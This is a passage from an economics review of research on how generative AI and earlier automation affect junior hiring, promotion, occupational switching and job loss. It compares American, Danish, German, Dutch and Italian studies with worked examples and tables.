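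Higher interest rates are another possible cause, as they are for the fall in first jobs. The researchers found that adopters had not reacted more than other firms to unexpected changes in monetary policy between 2015 and 2021. But rates rose much faster in 2022 than in any of those years, so this is only partial evidence against interest rates as the cause.

### Firms that spend heavily on AI

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, used spending records and reached almost the opposite conclusion. They followed 21,559 American firms that use Ramp, which processes corporate card and bill payments. They dated adoption to the start of a firm's first three-month run of spending at least $100 a month on AI. They classed the top third of adopters, ranked by early AI spending per employee, as high-intensity. These firms spent an average of $34 per employee a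 month, compared with $3 at the others.

Over the two years after adoption, total headcount was 10% higher at the heavy spenders than at comparable firms, and entry-level headcount was 12% higher. The junior share of their workforce rose by about 1.1 percentage points. At the lighter spenders, neither total nor entry-level headcount changed significantly, and the junior share fell by 0.5 percentage points.

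Growing firms are more likely to buy AI. In the year before adoption, median headcount growth was 8.9% at heavy AI spenders, 5.4% at light spenders and 1.6% at firms that never adopted it. To avoid mistaking this earlier growth for an effect of AI, Kharazian and colleagues compared each adopter with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later did so at a similar intensity.

This comparison is better, but the groups still differ somewhat. The heavy spenders' total headcount already differed significantly from the comparison group's in three of the 11 earlier months the researchers checked, and their entry-level headcount did in two. By chance alone, about one month in 20 would show such a difference.

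Funding could also explain part of the result. About 34% of adopters had venture capital backing, compared with under 10% of the firms that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and recruit staff in the same few months. Comparing it with a start-up that adopts a year later does not rule out this explanation, because the second firm may not have raised its money yet.

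The size of the later estimates makes this explanation more likely. Two years after adoption, the estimated gap in headcount reaches 57%, though few firms had been using AI for that long and the margin of error is wide. The average heavy spender had 27 employees before adoption, so its early AI bill was only about $900 a month. It seems unlikely that spending so little on software led a firm to hire 15 more people, unless it was already about to grow.

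The measure of intensity may also overstate AI spending per employee at growing firms, because it divides spending in the first three months by headcount before adoption. If a firm with 20 staff immediately hires ten more and buys everyone a $30 monthly subscription, it spends $900 a month, which counts as $45 per employee instead of $30. This can't account for much of the result by itself, since the estimated gap was only about 2% after three months. But firms that grow quickly for one quarter often keep growing.

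The gains were statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software, internet and media firms. Heavy spenders there grew by about 13%. The estimates for finance and industrial firms were slightly negative and close to zero, given their margins of error.

Ramp also has a commercial interest, since it processes payments to AI vendors. Two of the paper's three authors work for Ramp, and the third works for Revelio Labs, which sells the workforce data. Kharazian's (2026) newsletter for Ramp, *We can finally say AI isn’t killing jobs*, advises business owners who have tried AI without seeing gains to "keep at it". The paper discloses how adopters differ from other firms and includes the checks that count against its result, but the newsletter's headline goes far beyond what a study of one company's customers can support.

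### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers directly instead of using advertisements or spending records. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including office clerks, accountants, software developers and teachers. The latest round, in late 2024, had responses from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation through December 2024.

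Danish workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots changed no differently from others in employment, total pay, hires or separations. The same was true for early-career workers, and for workplaces that provided their own chatbot and training. Early-career employment did fall in exposed occupations, but the adopting workplaces were not responsible for the decline. The American study found a 9% fall after six quarters, which would be mid-2024, so an effect of that size had time to appear in the Danish data.

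Work inside these firms still changed. About 8% of chatbot users at workplaces with no AI policy had taken on new tasks because of the technology, compared with 17% where the employer promoted it. These tasks included checking the chatbot's output, drafting material with it and writing rules for its use. Most users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. There was no detectable effect on pay, with estimates ruling out an average change in earnings or hours of more than 2%, and daily users did no better than the rest.

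The researchers did find more movement between occupations. By December 2024, chatbot users were working more hours in their newest occupation than non-users. The gap averaged about 4% of a full-time job and opened only after ChatGPT's release. It was clearest in IT support and, to a lesser extent, office work. Chatbots may help people take on unfamiliar jobs, but people who have just changed jobs may also have more reason to use a chatbot. The earnings of users who switched occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. That comparison doesn't isolate the value of the chatbot, because people who switch occupation without one may also gain.

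AI may have affected Danish hiring even though adopting workplaces show no effect. About 40% of workers used chatbots even where their employer did not encourage it, so the comparison group was using the technology too. And if firms are hiring less because they expect AI to replace junior workers, those that have not adopted it may be cutting back just as much. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that this would push their estimates toward zero. They argue that effects on non-adopters are probably small, partly because almost none of the non-users they surveyed thought AI had affected their earnings. However, the survey covered people with jobs, and hiring cuts made in anticipation of AI would mostly harm people without them.

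### Why the results differ

The three studies measure different kinds of adoption at different kinds of firm.

| | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Kharazian and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of adoption | An advertisement for someone to introduce generative AI | At least $100 of AI spending a month for three months | Workers' reports of what their employer does |
| Sample | 281,000 American firms with regular hiring | 21,559 American firms that use Ramp | 7,000 Danish workplaces in exposed occupations |
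| Comparison group | Firms with no such advertisement | Later adopters with similar AI spending | Workplaces that don't encourage chatbots |
| End of data | March 2025 | February 2026 | December 2024 |
| Junior employment at adopters | 9% lower after six quarters | 12% higher at heavy spenders, no clear change at light ones | No clear change |

Both American studies use Revelio's seniority levels and count the bottom two as junior, so the definition of a junior can't explain why the studies conflict.

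Firm size probably matters more. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters average 546 employees, while Ramp's heavy spenders average 27. The heavy spenders are about 30% of the Ramp adopters but employ about 5% of their staff. Each had about ten juniors before adoption, so a 12% increase is roughly one extra person. The light spenders average 193 employees, which is closer to the firms in the other study. Their entry-level headcount fell by an estimated 1.7%, with a margin of error from about −5% to +2%. That is still far from the other study's 9% fall, but closer to it than the heavy spenders' 12% increase.

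The firms that each measure counts as adopters may also differ in other ways. A company that recruits an AI specialist has probably decided to reorganize some of its work, while one that buys subscriptions may only be giving its staff a new tool. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements are a good measure of chatbot use, since chatbots need no specialist to install. Spending records measure adoption more directly, but they miss free accounts, and Ramp's customers are more technical than most firms.

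Both American results could also be true, with large firms hiring fewer juniors while small software firms hire more. More of the openings for people starting their careers would then be at young companies, which tend to have fewer senior posts to move up to and are more likely to fail. None of these studies follows juniors from one kind of firm to the other, so they don't show how many of the lost openings reappear elsewhere.

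### Direct evidence on promotion

Of the three comparisons, only Hosseini and Lichtinger's reports a promotion rate. That rate can rise without anyone's prospects improving, because a firm that cuts hiring has fewer juniors who are too new to be promoted. Suppose juniors are never promoted in their first year and have a 10% chance in each later year. A firm with 100 juniors, 30 of them new, promotes seven people, or 7%. If it cuts hiring and has 90 juniors, 20 of them new, it still promotes seven people, but the rate is now 7.8%.

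The effect goes the other way if promotions tend to come early, as they seem to at large listed companies. Revelio Labs' *Your Company’s Promotion Intensity Can Have a Major Impact on Your Career* (2026) found that workers are most likely to be promoted early in a role, and that those already promoted once are more likely to be promoted again. To interpret a change in the promotion rate, researchers would therefore need to compare juniors who have spent the same amount of time in the job.

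The Revelio analysis measures promotion more directly than most research does, by counting internal promotions over 12 months for every 100 employees at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The rate rose in 2021 and 2022, when firms were competing for staff, and fell from 2023 to 2025. Some companies promote 10–12 people per 100 each year and others only one to three. Among workers with similar roles, pay and promotion histories, those at a firm whose promotion rate is one standard deviation higher are about 1.2 percentage points more likely to be promoted in a given year.

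The analysis doesn't identify which companies use AI, so the decline since 2022 may have nothing to do with it. When fewer people leave for other firms, fewer senior posts open up, and promotion slows with or without new technology. The decline is also compatible with the small increase in promotion that Hosseini and Lichtinger found at firms adopting AI. They measured that increase relative to other firms, so promotion could have fallen at adopters too, but by less. They also left out the 800 or so firms with the most new hires, which probably include many S&P 500 companies.

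Some claims about promotion are made without counting promotions. In their December 2025 draft, for example, Azar and colleagues saw that more new positions were mid-level and fewer were junior, and inferred that firms were promoting people faster.

A different question is which workers move up as the technology spreads. Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany (2026), in *Navigating the skill diversity frontier*, studied 2.4 million American LinkedIn users who had listed at least five skills before 2022. They used the skills that people listed between 2020 and 2022 to predict their careers from 2023 to 2025. They sorted 16,753 skills into broad domains according to which ones tend to appear together on profiles, then calculated how many domains each person's skills effectively covered:

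diversity = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of a person's skills in each domain, and the sum runs over all the domains. Suppose Ruth lists eight skills, two each in accounting, software, customer service and management. Her diversity is 4. If five of the eight were in accounting and one in each of the other domains, her diversity would fall to 2.9 because her skills would be less evenly spread.

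Specialists have less room to develop diverse skills, so the researchers divided workers into 100 groups with similar degrees of specialization and compared each person with the one in the same group whose skills were most diverse. If that person scored 6, Ruth's score of 4 would put her two-thirds of the way to what they call the "diversity frontier". People close to the frontier were more likely than equally specialized people with narrower skills to be promoted, learn new skills and move into occupations less exposed to automation.

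For someone like Ruth, this suggests that learning the payroll software and some management may help more than another accounting course. But Carpanelli and colleagues claim only that broad skills predict promotion, not that they cause it. Ambitious people may both learn more widely and push harder for promotion. The researchers adjusted for the number of skills people listed and how often they updated their profiles, but this only partly addresses the problem. They also define promotion as a move to a more senior role, which seems to include moves to a new employer. And the study has no data on whether the employer had adopted AI, so it can't show that the technology made broad skills more valuable.

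Older technologies offer some evidence on whether firms move existing staff into better work. Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg studied German firms that introduced new technology and reorganized. These firms came to need fewer people for routine jobs relative to abstract ones, which involve analysis or managing others. Yet the affected workers were no more likely to end up out of work, because firms retrained many of them for abstract jobs. Older workers, however, did worse. Moving from routine to abstract work often means a better job, but it isn't always a promotion. If generative AI mainly reduces hiring, this kind of retraining won't help the people who are never hired.

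### Managers

How quickly juniors move up also depends on the number of posts above them, which AI could reduce or increase. Hosseini and Lichtinger's results can't show which it does, because their senior group includes everyone from associates to top executives.

Kharazian and colleagues report that the number of managers and higher-ranking staff at the heavy spenders rose by about 7%, compared with 12% for entry-level staff. So there were more senior posts, but about 5% more juniors competing for each one (1.12/1.07 = 1.05). Managers' share of the workforce fell by 1.5 percentage points at these firms. It rose by 0.7 points at the light spenders, where the number of managers did not change significantly.

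Growth could explain the pattern at heavy spenders. A start-up often begins with founders and a few experienced people, then adds juniors as it expands, so its share of managers falls even if nobody uses AI. The light spenders are larger and grew little after adoption, so they are better evidence about established firms. Their small shift toward managers is consistent with recruiting fewer beginners, but the study doesn't break the change down into hires, departures and promotions.

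A count of managers is also a poor measure of layers of management, because Revelio's ranks don't reflect who reports to whom. If a firm had staff report straight to the department head instead of to team leaders, the former team leaders might keep their titles and still appear in the data as managers, even though the juniors below them would have lost the next role they could be promoted into.

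## Changing occupation or industry

A clerk who gets few offers from rival firms and sees no chance of promotion can still look for a different kind of work. If enough people in shrinking occupations switch, automation can remove many jobs without leaving many people unemployed. How well this works depends on which occupations and industries they can move into.

### What makes a switch possible

Changing occupations is easiest when the new job uses many of the same skills as the old one. If Ruth moved from accounts to payroll, she would still be entering payments and chasing errors, and she might need a few weeks to learn the tax rules. Nursing would use almost none of her experience, and it requires a license that takes years to earn. Location also matters, because a growing hospital 200 miles away is little help to someone whose family can't move. Employers must also be hiring, so if the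 same software is shrinking both accounts and payroll, the similarity between them won't be enough to get Ruth a job.

Koca (2025), in *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes*, used German employment records from 1998 to 2021 to estimate the cost of switching occupations. Koca inferred a high cost where few people made a move that would raise their pay. The cost has a fixed part that depends on the occupation a worker leaves, plus a part that grows with the distance between the old and new occupations. Koca measured distance using 160 attributes from O\*NET, such as the importance of mathematics or negotiation.

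Leaving finance, accounting and tax work costs the equivalent of 91% of the average wage, compared with 47% for retail sales and 39% for cleaning. The three most expensive fields to leave (finance and accounting, computing, and business management) are among the four that Koca rated most exposed to AI. These costs include anything that keeps people in their field, so part of the cost of leaving accounting may be that accountants enjoy the work.

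### Maps of likely moves

Measures of distance like Koca's compare occupations by what people do in them. The other common method is to count the moves people have made between occupations. In *Automation and occupational mobility*, del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2019) used American job changes from 2010 to 2017 to link 464 occupations, with stronger links where moves were more common. Past moves reflect licenses and employers' habits, which a comparison of tasks can miss. But they also reflect who was hiring at the time, so a viable move will look impossible if nobody had a reason to make it.

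In their model, an unemployed person sends one application per period. The share of people from occupation *i* who apply to occupation *j* is

*q*<sub>ij</sub> = *v*<sub>j</sub>*A*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>l</sub> *v*<sub>l</sub>*A*<sub>il</sub>

where *v*<sub>j</sub> is the number of vacancies in *j*, *A*<sub>ij</sub> is the strength of the link, and the sum covers every occupation, including the person's own.

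In a hypothetical town with three occupations, 100 accounts clerks are unemployed. New software then removes most vacancies for accounts clerks and half of those for payroll clerks.

| Occupation | Link from accounts clerk | Vacancies before | Applications before | Vacancies after | Applications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts clerk | 0.5 | 20 | 50 | 4 | 20 |
| Payroll clerk | 0.4 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
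| Hospital admissions clerk | 0.1 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 |

Before the software is introduced, multiplying link by vacancies gives 10 for accounts, 4 for payroll and 6 for the hospital, so half of the accounts clerks apply for accounts jobs. Afterwards the products are 2, 2 and 6, and 60% apply to the hospital. Payroll is the natural next job for an accounts clerk, but its share of applicants stays at 20% because it is shrinking too.

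del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the full network. They cut demand in each occupation according to Frey and Osborne's estimates, made before large language models, of how likely computers were to take it over. They added the same number of jobs in less affected occupations, so the total stayed constant. Unemployment still rose from 5.3% to a peak of 6.7%. In a version where anyone could do any job, it rose only from 4.1% to 4.7%.

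Neighboring occupations tend to have similar automation risks, so some workers have few good alternatives within reach. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides had the same estimated automation risk (0.72), but in a simulation, long-term unemployment rose by 19% among dispatchers and fell by about as much among pharmacy aides.

These numbers are not forecasts. The model treats a probability of automation as the share of jobs that disappear, and it leaves out pay. It also assumes that people can move anywhere, which makes switching look easier than it is. Its assumption that the links never change may make switching look harder than it is.

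### Competition in the new occupation

In the invented town, the admissions clerks are also worse off, although software has not changed their work. Suppose 40 of them are unemployed as well and all apply within their own occupation. The change then raises the number of applicants for 60 hospital vacancies from 70 to 100.

In the model, applicants pick vacancies at random, so some vacancies attract several people and others none. If *s* people apply for *v* vacancies, employers fill about *v*(1 − e<sup>−s/v</sup>) of them. An admissions clerk's chance of being hired in a given period falls from 59% to 49%, and the average accounts clerk's falls from 45% to 38%. The drop is larger for admissions clerks, even though the software didn't affect their work.

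del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give the example of childcare workers, who were at less direct risk than statistical technicians. The technicians could move into several safer occupations, but displaced people from elsewhere could move into childcare, so the childcare workers might end up facing more unemployment. An exposure score for childcare would not reveal this, because it rates each occupation separately.

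Koca adds pay to the analysis. Switchers limit their own losses by moving but compete with the people already in the new occupation. In the model, a worker's pay is

*w* = *M* × *p* × *z*, with *M* = 1/(1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share of the occupation's tasks that AI takes over, *p* is the price of what the occupation produces and *z* is the worker's own productivity. AI does its tasks for free, and workers spend the time they save on the tasks that remain. For finance and accounting, *m* is 0.61, so *M* is about 2.6. Pay there rises unless the price falls by more than 61%.

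In Koca's simulation it falls by less, because customers readily buy more of whatever gets cheaper. As a result, the largest flow of workers is out of manufacturing and construction and into business, law and administration, the most exposed group. Generalists, who are about equally good at many occupations, gain relative to specialists, who would give up their main advantage by switching.

The direction of that flow depends heavily on the assumptions. The model has no unemployment. If customers didn't want much more accounting, its price could fall far enough to drive people out of the occupation. Koca describes a parallel study of Denmark by Smeets, Tian and Traiberman, who assume that the outputs of different industries are hard to substitute for one another. They find that lower-paid workers end up worse off in absolute terms.

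### Testing the mobility trap

*AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, by Song, Brand, Yang and Lachanski (2026), examines the actual moves of Americans who started in a highly exposed occupation, using the annual CPS supplement for even-numbered years from 2018 to 2024. They classed occupations as declining, stable or growing according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year projections. In the latest projections, a declining occupation is expected to lose at least 1% of its jobs, and a growing one to gain at least 5%.

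The study's headline finding is that people in declining occupations are 5.2 times more likely to move to another declining occupation than to a growing one, but its counts of the two moves are much closer than that. Of every 1,000 people who changed occupation, 267 left declining ones. Of these, 101 entered another declining occupation, 92 a stable one and 74 a growing one. The table gives the counts for all three groups as percentages, along with the study's estimates of how many moved up (to median pay at least 5% higher).

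| Left an occupation that was | Entered declining | Entered stable | Entered growing | Moved up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 38% | 34% | 28% | 41% |
| Stable | 23% | 47% | 29% | 34% |
| Growing | 18% | 33% | 50% | 31% |

(The last column is a prediction for white high school graduates aged 35 to 56 in 2024. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

People leaving declining occupations were about 1.4 times as likely to enter another declining occupation as a growing one. Growing occupations have roughly twice as many jobs as declining ones, so people who picked jobs at random would enter them twice as often. Relative to the number of jobs, movers were therefore about 2.8 times as likely to enter a declining occupation as a growing one. The 5.2 figure comes from a model that adjusts for the size of each occupation.

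The model measures this preference as odds relative to entering a stable occupation. For people leaving declining occupations, the size-adjusted odds are 2.44 for another declining occupation and 0.47 for a growing one, and

2.44/0.47 = 5.2

The headline figure is therefore a ratio of two size-adjusted odds ratios. It is probably larger than 2.8 because the model also lets the choice of destination vary with age, sex, race, education and year. The main coefficients in such a model usually describe one reference type of worker rather than the average mover.

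The same calculation gives 1.48/0.43 = 3.4 for people leaving stable occupations and 1.32/0.70 = 1.9 for people leaving growing ones. The ratio for people leaving declining occupations is only about 1.5 times the ratio for those leaving stable ones (5.2/3.4). Declining occupations therefore attract a disproportionate number of movers from all three groups. One reason may be that the number of jobs in an occupation is a poor guide to the number of openings. In 2020, for example, the Bureau expected jobs for computer programmers to fall by 10% over ten years, but it still projected 9,700 openings a year, all to replace people who left.

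The data still support a milder version of the trap, because people leaving declining occupations entered other declining ones more often (38% of the time) than the other two groups did (23% and 18%). The network model would predict this if people move to similar work and similar work has similar prospects.

Other results in the study fit the idea of a trap less well. About 10.1% of people in declining occupations switched each year, the same as in stable ones and barely more than the 9.5% in growing ones. Those who left declining occupations also had the best chance of moving up, partly because they started lower. Declining occupations pay about $50,000 a year on average and growing ones $71,000, so more of the alternatives pay better. The abstract's figure of nearly 70% moving sideways or down matches the result for moves from one declining occupation to another, not for everyone who leaves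 a declining occupation.

The study also can't show that AI caused the pattern. Three of its four survey years came before ChatGPT's release, and it has no comparison group of less exposed occupations, where people may move in much the same way.

### Are people leaving exposed occupations?

If workers thought AI was about to ruin their occupation, more of them should be leaving it. In *AI and Jobs*, a report for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) checked whether this was happening. They sorted workers into fifths by Felten's exposure score, then calculated how likely each group was to be in a different occupation a year later.

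People in the most exposed fifth change occupation more often than others, but their rate had been roughly flat since mid-2022 and was still lower than before the pandemic. Moves from the most exposed fifth to less exposed occupations began to fall in 2019 and were still well below their 2018 level in early 2025. Four other exposure measures gave similar results.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag correctly conclude that exposed workers are not moving to safer occupations. But a low rate of switching, like a low rate of changing employer, could mean either that workers are content or that they cannot get hired elsewhere. The analysis also ends before some of the changes that other studies found in late 2025 and 2026.

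A later study, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers the group whose employment has fallen most. It estimates that the rate at which young people moved from the most exposed fifth of occupations to less exposed ones rose by 0.9 percentage points from a base of 5.5%. The standard error was 0.6 points, so the increase could easily be due to chance. Moves in the opposite direction hardly changed.

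Revelio Labs' *AI Prompts a Rise in Career Changes* (2026) reports that 38.5% of people who changed jobs in 2025 also changed job category, for instance from engineering to finance, up from 35% in 2019. This share can rise without more workers changing category, because the number of job changers can fall. The invented figures below illustrate this for 1,000 workers.

| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
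| Job changes | 200 | 160 |
| Share that are career changes | 35% | 38.5% |
| Career changes | 70 | 62 |
| Job changes within the same category | 130 | 98 |

Here the share rises as much as Revelio reports, but eight fewer people change career. With these shares, the number of career changes falls whenever total job changes drop by more than 9%, and moves between employers in exposed occupations have fallen by much more than that relative to other occupations. A rising share may even be a bad sign. If openings in people's own field become scarce, moves within the field will fall first, and some of the remaining switchers will have changed career because they had to.

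The career changes that Revelio Labs highlights are mostly open to people with technical training. The fastest-growing destinations include AI project coordinator, AI engineer and data center technician. Recruits to the two AI roles come mainly from academic research, data analysis and manufacturing engineering. Advertisements for these AI roles rose by 33% in two years, while those for data analysts fell by 15% and those for research scientists by 25%. A data analyst who becomes an AI engineer is responding to both changes, but an accounts clerk probably can't make the same move. Fast growth can also involve few people when an occupation starts small.

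About 28% of all career changes happen within the same company, compared with 18% of changes into AI roles. People who change careers this way don't have to persuade a new employer to hire them for work they haven't done before. Internal career changes were even more important when robots spread through German factories.

### German factories and the service sector

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) followed German workers from 1994 to 2014 using social security records. They used the mix of industries in each of 402 local areas in 1994 to predict how many robots the area would gain. An area that made cars would gain far more than one that made measuring instruments. German firms might have bought robots because business was good, so they isolated the part of the increase that matched robot adoption in the same industries abroad.

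Each additional robot was associated with a loss of about 1.7 manufacturing jobs and a gain of about 2.0 jobs elsewhere, mainly in services that firms buy from other firms, such as IT, cleaning and security. Dauth and colleagues describe the losses as fully offset. Their best estimates support this, but neither the loss nor the gain is clearly different from zero under their stricter method of calculating standard errors.

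Factory workers generally didn't move into the new service jobs. The next table shows where the change in each sector came from, in percentage points of employment growth for each additional robot per 1,000 workers.

| Workers, by what they were doing in 1994 | Manufacturing | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Same sector, and still at the same plant in 2014 | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| Same sector, but at a different plant in 2014 | −0.25 | −0.04 |
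| Not yet in the labor market | −0.25 | +0.57 |
| Working in the other sector, same area | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Working in another area | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Not employed | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| **Total** | **−0.47** | **+0.72** |

More than three-quarters of the employment growth outside manufacturing came from people who had not yet started work in 1994, and most of the rest came from people who had worked in other parts of the country. Robots did not increase the number of local factory workers who moved into services. Employment shifted from manufacturing to services largely because young people started their careers in services instead. More young people also went to university, and fewer completed apprenticeships.

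Workers who already had factory jobs became more likely to stay at the same plant. About 75% of the extra people who stayed had changed occupation by 2014, and their new occupations tended to be better paid and less routine. A separate analysis followed about 720,000 manufacturing workers, aged 22 to 44 in 1994, for 20 years. The table compares workers in an industry that installed many robots (the 75th percentile) with those in an industry that installed few (the 25th).

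| Where the worker spent the time | Difference in days worked over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Same employer, same occupation | +71 |
| Same employer, different occupation | +101 |
| Different employer, same occupation | −124 |
| Different employer, different occupation | −18 (not significant) |

Robots led workers to switch occupations more often and employers less often. Counting only people who changed employer would have missed most of this adjustment.

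German institutions probably helped workers stay at their plants. In areas with above-average union membership, the increase in workers staying at their plant was about twice as large as elsewhere. Dauth and colleagues suggest that high firing costs and strong worker representation gave firms a reason to find new tasks for their staff, although heavily unionized areas may differ in other ways too. These protections did not help people who had already left their plant, and they don't guarantee that firms will keep recruiting.

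### Office industries since 2022

There is much less evidence on moves out of information, finance and professional services, the American industries where generative AI has spread fastest. Available data show how many people these industries employ and how often their staff leave, but reveal little about which industries they move to.

Employment figures don't suggest a mass departure. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that 36% of publishing businesses, a group within the information sector, reported using AI in 2025. Employment in publishing surged after the pandemic, then fell and settled above its earlier level. In data processing, where 35% of businesses used AI, employment had been flat since 2023 after years of growth. Over-hiring could explain both patterns as easily as AI. Employment can also stay flat whether many workers or almost none change industry, as long as new recruits replace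 those who leave.

Other evidence partly resembles the German experience. Existing staff in exposed American office jobs have tended to stay, while employment of young people has grown in less exposed occupations. If the resemblance holds, the main movement between industries will be among people choosing their first job, and records of people who switch will include almost none of it.

Young Germans who could not start in a factory could look for work in business services, which were expanding and which robots had hardly affected. Generative AI, by contrast, affects banks, law firms and software companies at the same time, so a graduate who can't find a first job in one may have trouble in the others. Nursing has been less affected, but it requires a different education, and someone who has just finished an accounting degree can't easily start another.

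## Losing a job to automation and finding work again

Ruth lost her job at 43, when her company closed her office. Far fewer people lose a job this way than miss out on an offer or a promotion, but each of them may lose much more. Economists have followed workers like her through several earlier kinds of automation, sometimes for decades.

### Telling automation apart from ordinary turnover

Payroll records rarely show whether a company closed an office because rent rose, customers left or software took over the work. Many people also leave their employer in years without major changes, so researchers measuring the effect of automation have to estimate how many would have left anyway.

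Firms that automate, like the AI adopters in Ramp's data, tend to be growing faster already. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) found that employment at automating Dutch firms grew about two percentage points a year faster than at other firms. Suppose three firms each have 100 long-serving employees. The first automates this year and loses 12 of them. The second never automates but is slowly losing customers, and it also loses 12. The third is growing and will automate in six years, and it loses nine. Compared with the second firm, the first seems to have displaced nobody. But the third firm is more like the first, and comparing those two shows that automation displaced three people.

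A study that covers only the people still on the payroll after a firm automates will miss everyone who left. The better studies therefore select workers before the technology arrives and track them whether they stay, change jobs, become unemployed or retire.

### Dutch firms with a jump in automation spending

Bessen and colleagues used an annual survey of Dutch firms in every private industry except finance. Firms report what they pay outside specialists for automation, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The researchers counted a spike in any year when a firm's automation spending, as a share of its average total costs, was at least three times its usual level. A firm that normally spends 0.4% would have to spend at least 1.2%. Of the 35,567 firms in the data, 29% had at least one spike between 2000 and 2016.

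The researchers followed people who had worked for the firm for at least three years before the spike. They compared them with people on similar pay, in the same industry, at firms whose own spike came five or more years later. Average yearly earnings fell by about 1% in the year of the spike, and the loss grew to 3% four years later. The total loss over the five years was 10% of one year's pay, or about €4,000. Bessen and colleagues put this total at 9% in the final version, published in 2025.

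The €4,000 loss is an average over all workers, including the majority who kept their jobs. If only ten in every 100 lost anything, each would have lost €40,000, about a full year's pay. The data don't show exactly how unevenly the loss was spread, but in the fifth year, workers at automating firms had a 12.5% chance of leaving, compared with 8.8% in the comparison group.

Departures increased gradually, unlike in a mass layoff. Dutch firms find it expensive to dismiss permanent staff, and getting a new system working properly can take years.

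Time out of work seems to explain only part of the lost earnings, judging by Bessen and colleagues' own figures. Over five years, workers at automating firms spent about 13 more days out of work than the comparison group, which is less than 4% of a year. The researchers attribute the loss mainly to this time because they found no clear change in daily pay, but a drop in daily pay too small for the study to detect reliably may account for much of the rest.

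Unemployment benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost earnings. By the fifth year, 2.0% of the workers at automating firms had retired early, compared with 1.7% of the others. Workers at automating firms were also slightly more likely to have become self-employed. Losses were larger for older workers and those at small firms. They were also larger for workers who earned little for their age in the 2020 draft, and for workers with a medium level of education in the published version.

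People who had joined within the previous three years lost nothing on average. They may have found it easier to adapt because they had less invested in the old way of working. But the firm may have hired some of them to work with the new system, in which case their experience is weak evidence of how newcomers in general cope with automation.

When the researchers repeated the analysis for jumps in computer investment, they found no loss of earnings and no increase in workers leaving. Users can program a computer for many tasks, whereas an automated checkout comes ready to do a particular job.

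A spending spike could coincide with another upheaval, such as a new manager who both buys machines and cuts staff. Leaving out firms that seemed to have changed managers made the losses somewhat smaller but didn't eliminate them. A bigger limitation is that the data don't include occupations, so the average combines checkout staff with head office staff, who may have gained.

### Workers in replaceable tasks, their colleagues and their rivals

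In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) separated these groups for one technology. They used Dutch trade records from 2009 to 2020 to find industrial firms that had imported robots, and linked those firms to tax records on pay and hours. Only 218 firms adopted robots, but these firms were large and employed about 6% of the workers.

The researchers call workers "directly affected" if robots can do their tasks. They tried defining this group in three ways: as people in routine blue-collar jobs, as people whose job titles match something robots do (such as welding or painting), and as people with little education. Everyone else is "indirectly affected", such as an engineer whose plant can now produce more. The table gives the estimated change in hourly pay after a firm adopts robots.

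| Definition of directly affected | Directly affected | Colleagues | Directly affected, same person over time | Colleagues, same person over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine blue-collar job | −5.4% | +3.4% | −0.8% | +1.5% |
| Replaceable job title | −6.1% | +3.2% | −1.4% | +1.4% |
| Little education | −6.9% | +4.9% | −1.3% | +1.8% |

The last two columns are the better guide because they compare each person's pay before and after adoption. Firms that later bought robots already employed unusually well-paid people in the jobs that robots can't do, and some of that older gap wrongly appears in the first two columns as an effect of the robots. In the last two columns, colleagues clearly gained, but none of the losses for directly affected workers is statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence that the gap between the two groups widened is much stronger. Within the same firm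 and year, directly affected workers' pay fell by 2–3% relative to their colleagues' pay.

Job loss followed a similar pattern. Directly affected workers became about 1.2 percentage points less likely to be employed than their colleagues, but the fall in their own employment rate (0.8 points) could be due to chance. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that strict Dutch dismissal rules limited job losses. Their method may also miss some losses because it keeps people in the data for only one year after they become unemployed. For the same reason, the study can't show how long anyone took to find work.

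Robots can also eliminate jobs at firms that don't use them. If a furniture maker automates and cuts its prices, a rival without robots may lose orders and need fewer workers. One study measured this competition as the share of an industry's sales that went to robot adopters. When that share rose by one standard deviation, hours worked at firms without robots fell by 6%.

Within these rival firms, directly affected workers' pay fell by about 4% relative to their colleagues'. The colleagues earned about 3% more, probably because the adopters were trying to hire people like them. It is unclear whether directly affected workers' pay fell in absolute terms, because the estimate changes from negative to positive when the researchers follow the same people over time.

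A welder may lose his job because a competing company installed robots, and the cause would not appear in his own employer's spending records. Using firms like his employer as a comparison group would therefore miss some of the jobs lost to automation.

### Why automation can seem to protect workers

Battisti, Brunetti and colleagues (2024) found a more positive result in Italy. In *Automation and young workers' job trajectories*, they linked official records of when jobs began and ended to a 2018 survey of firms, and followed workers aged up to 30 from 2018 to mid-2023. Those who had worked for a firm that invested in technologies such as robots or big data were 8–10% more likely to be employed later.

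The study focuses on the period after Italy lifted its pandemic ban on dismissals in 2021. The ban had stopped many firms from cutting staff, so its end was a good time to see whose jobs were secure. Automation could have made jobs more secure by making firms more productive and workers more useful.

Selection could produce the same result. Firms that can afford robots are often bigger and better run, so they can be more selective about applicants. Their recruits might have stayed in work wherever they had started. These firms may also have fared better in the pandemic for reasons unrelated to robots.

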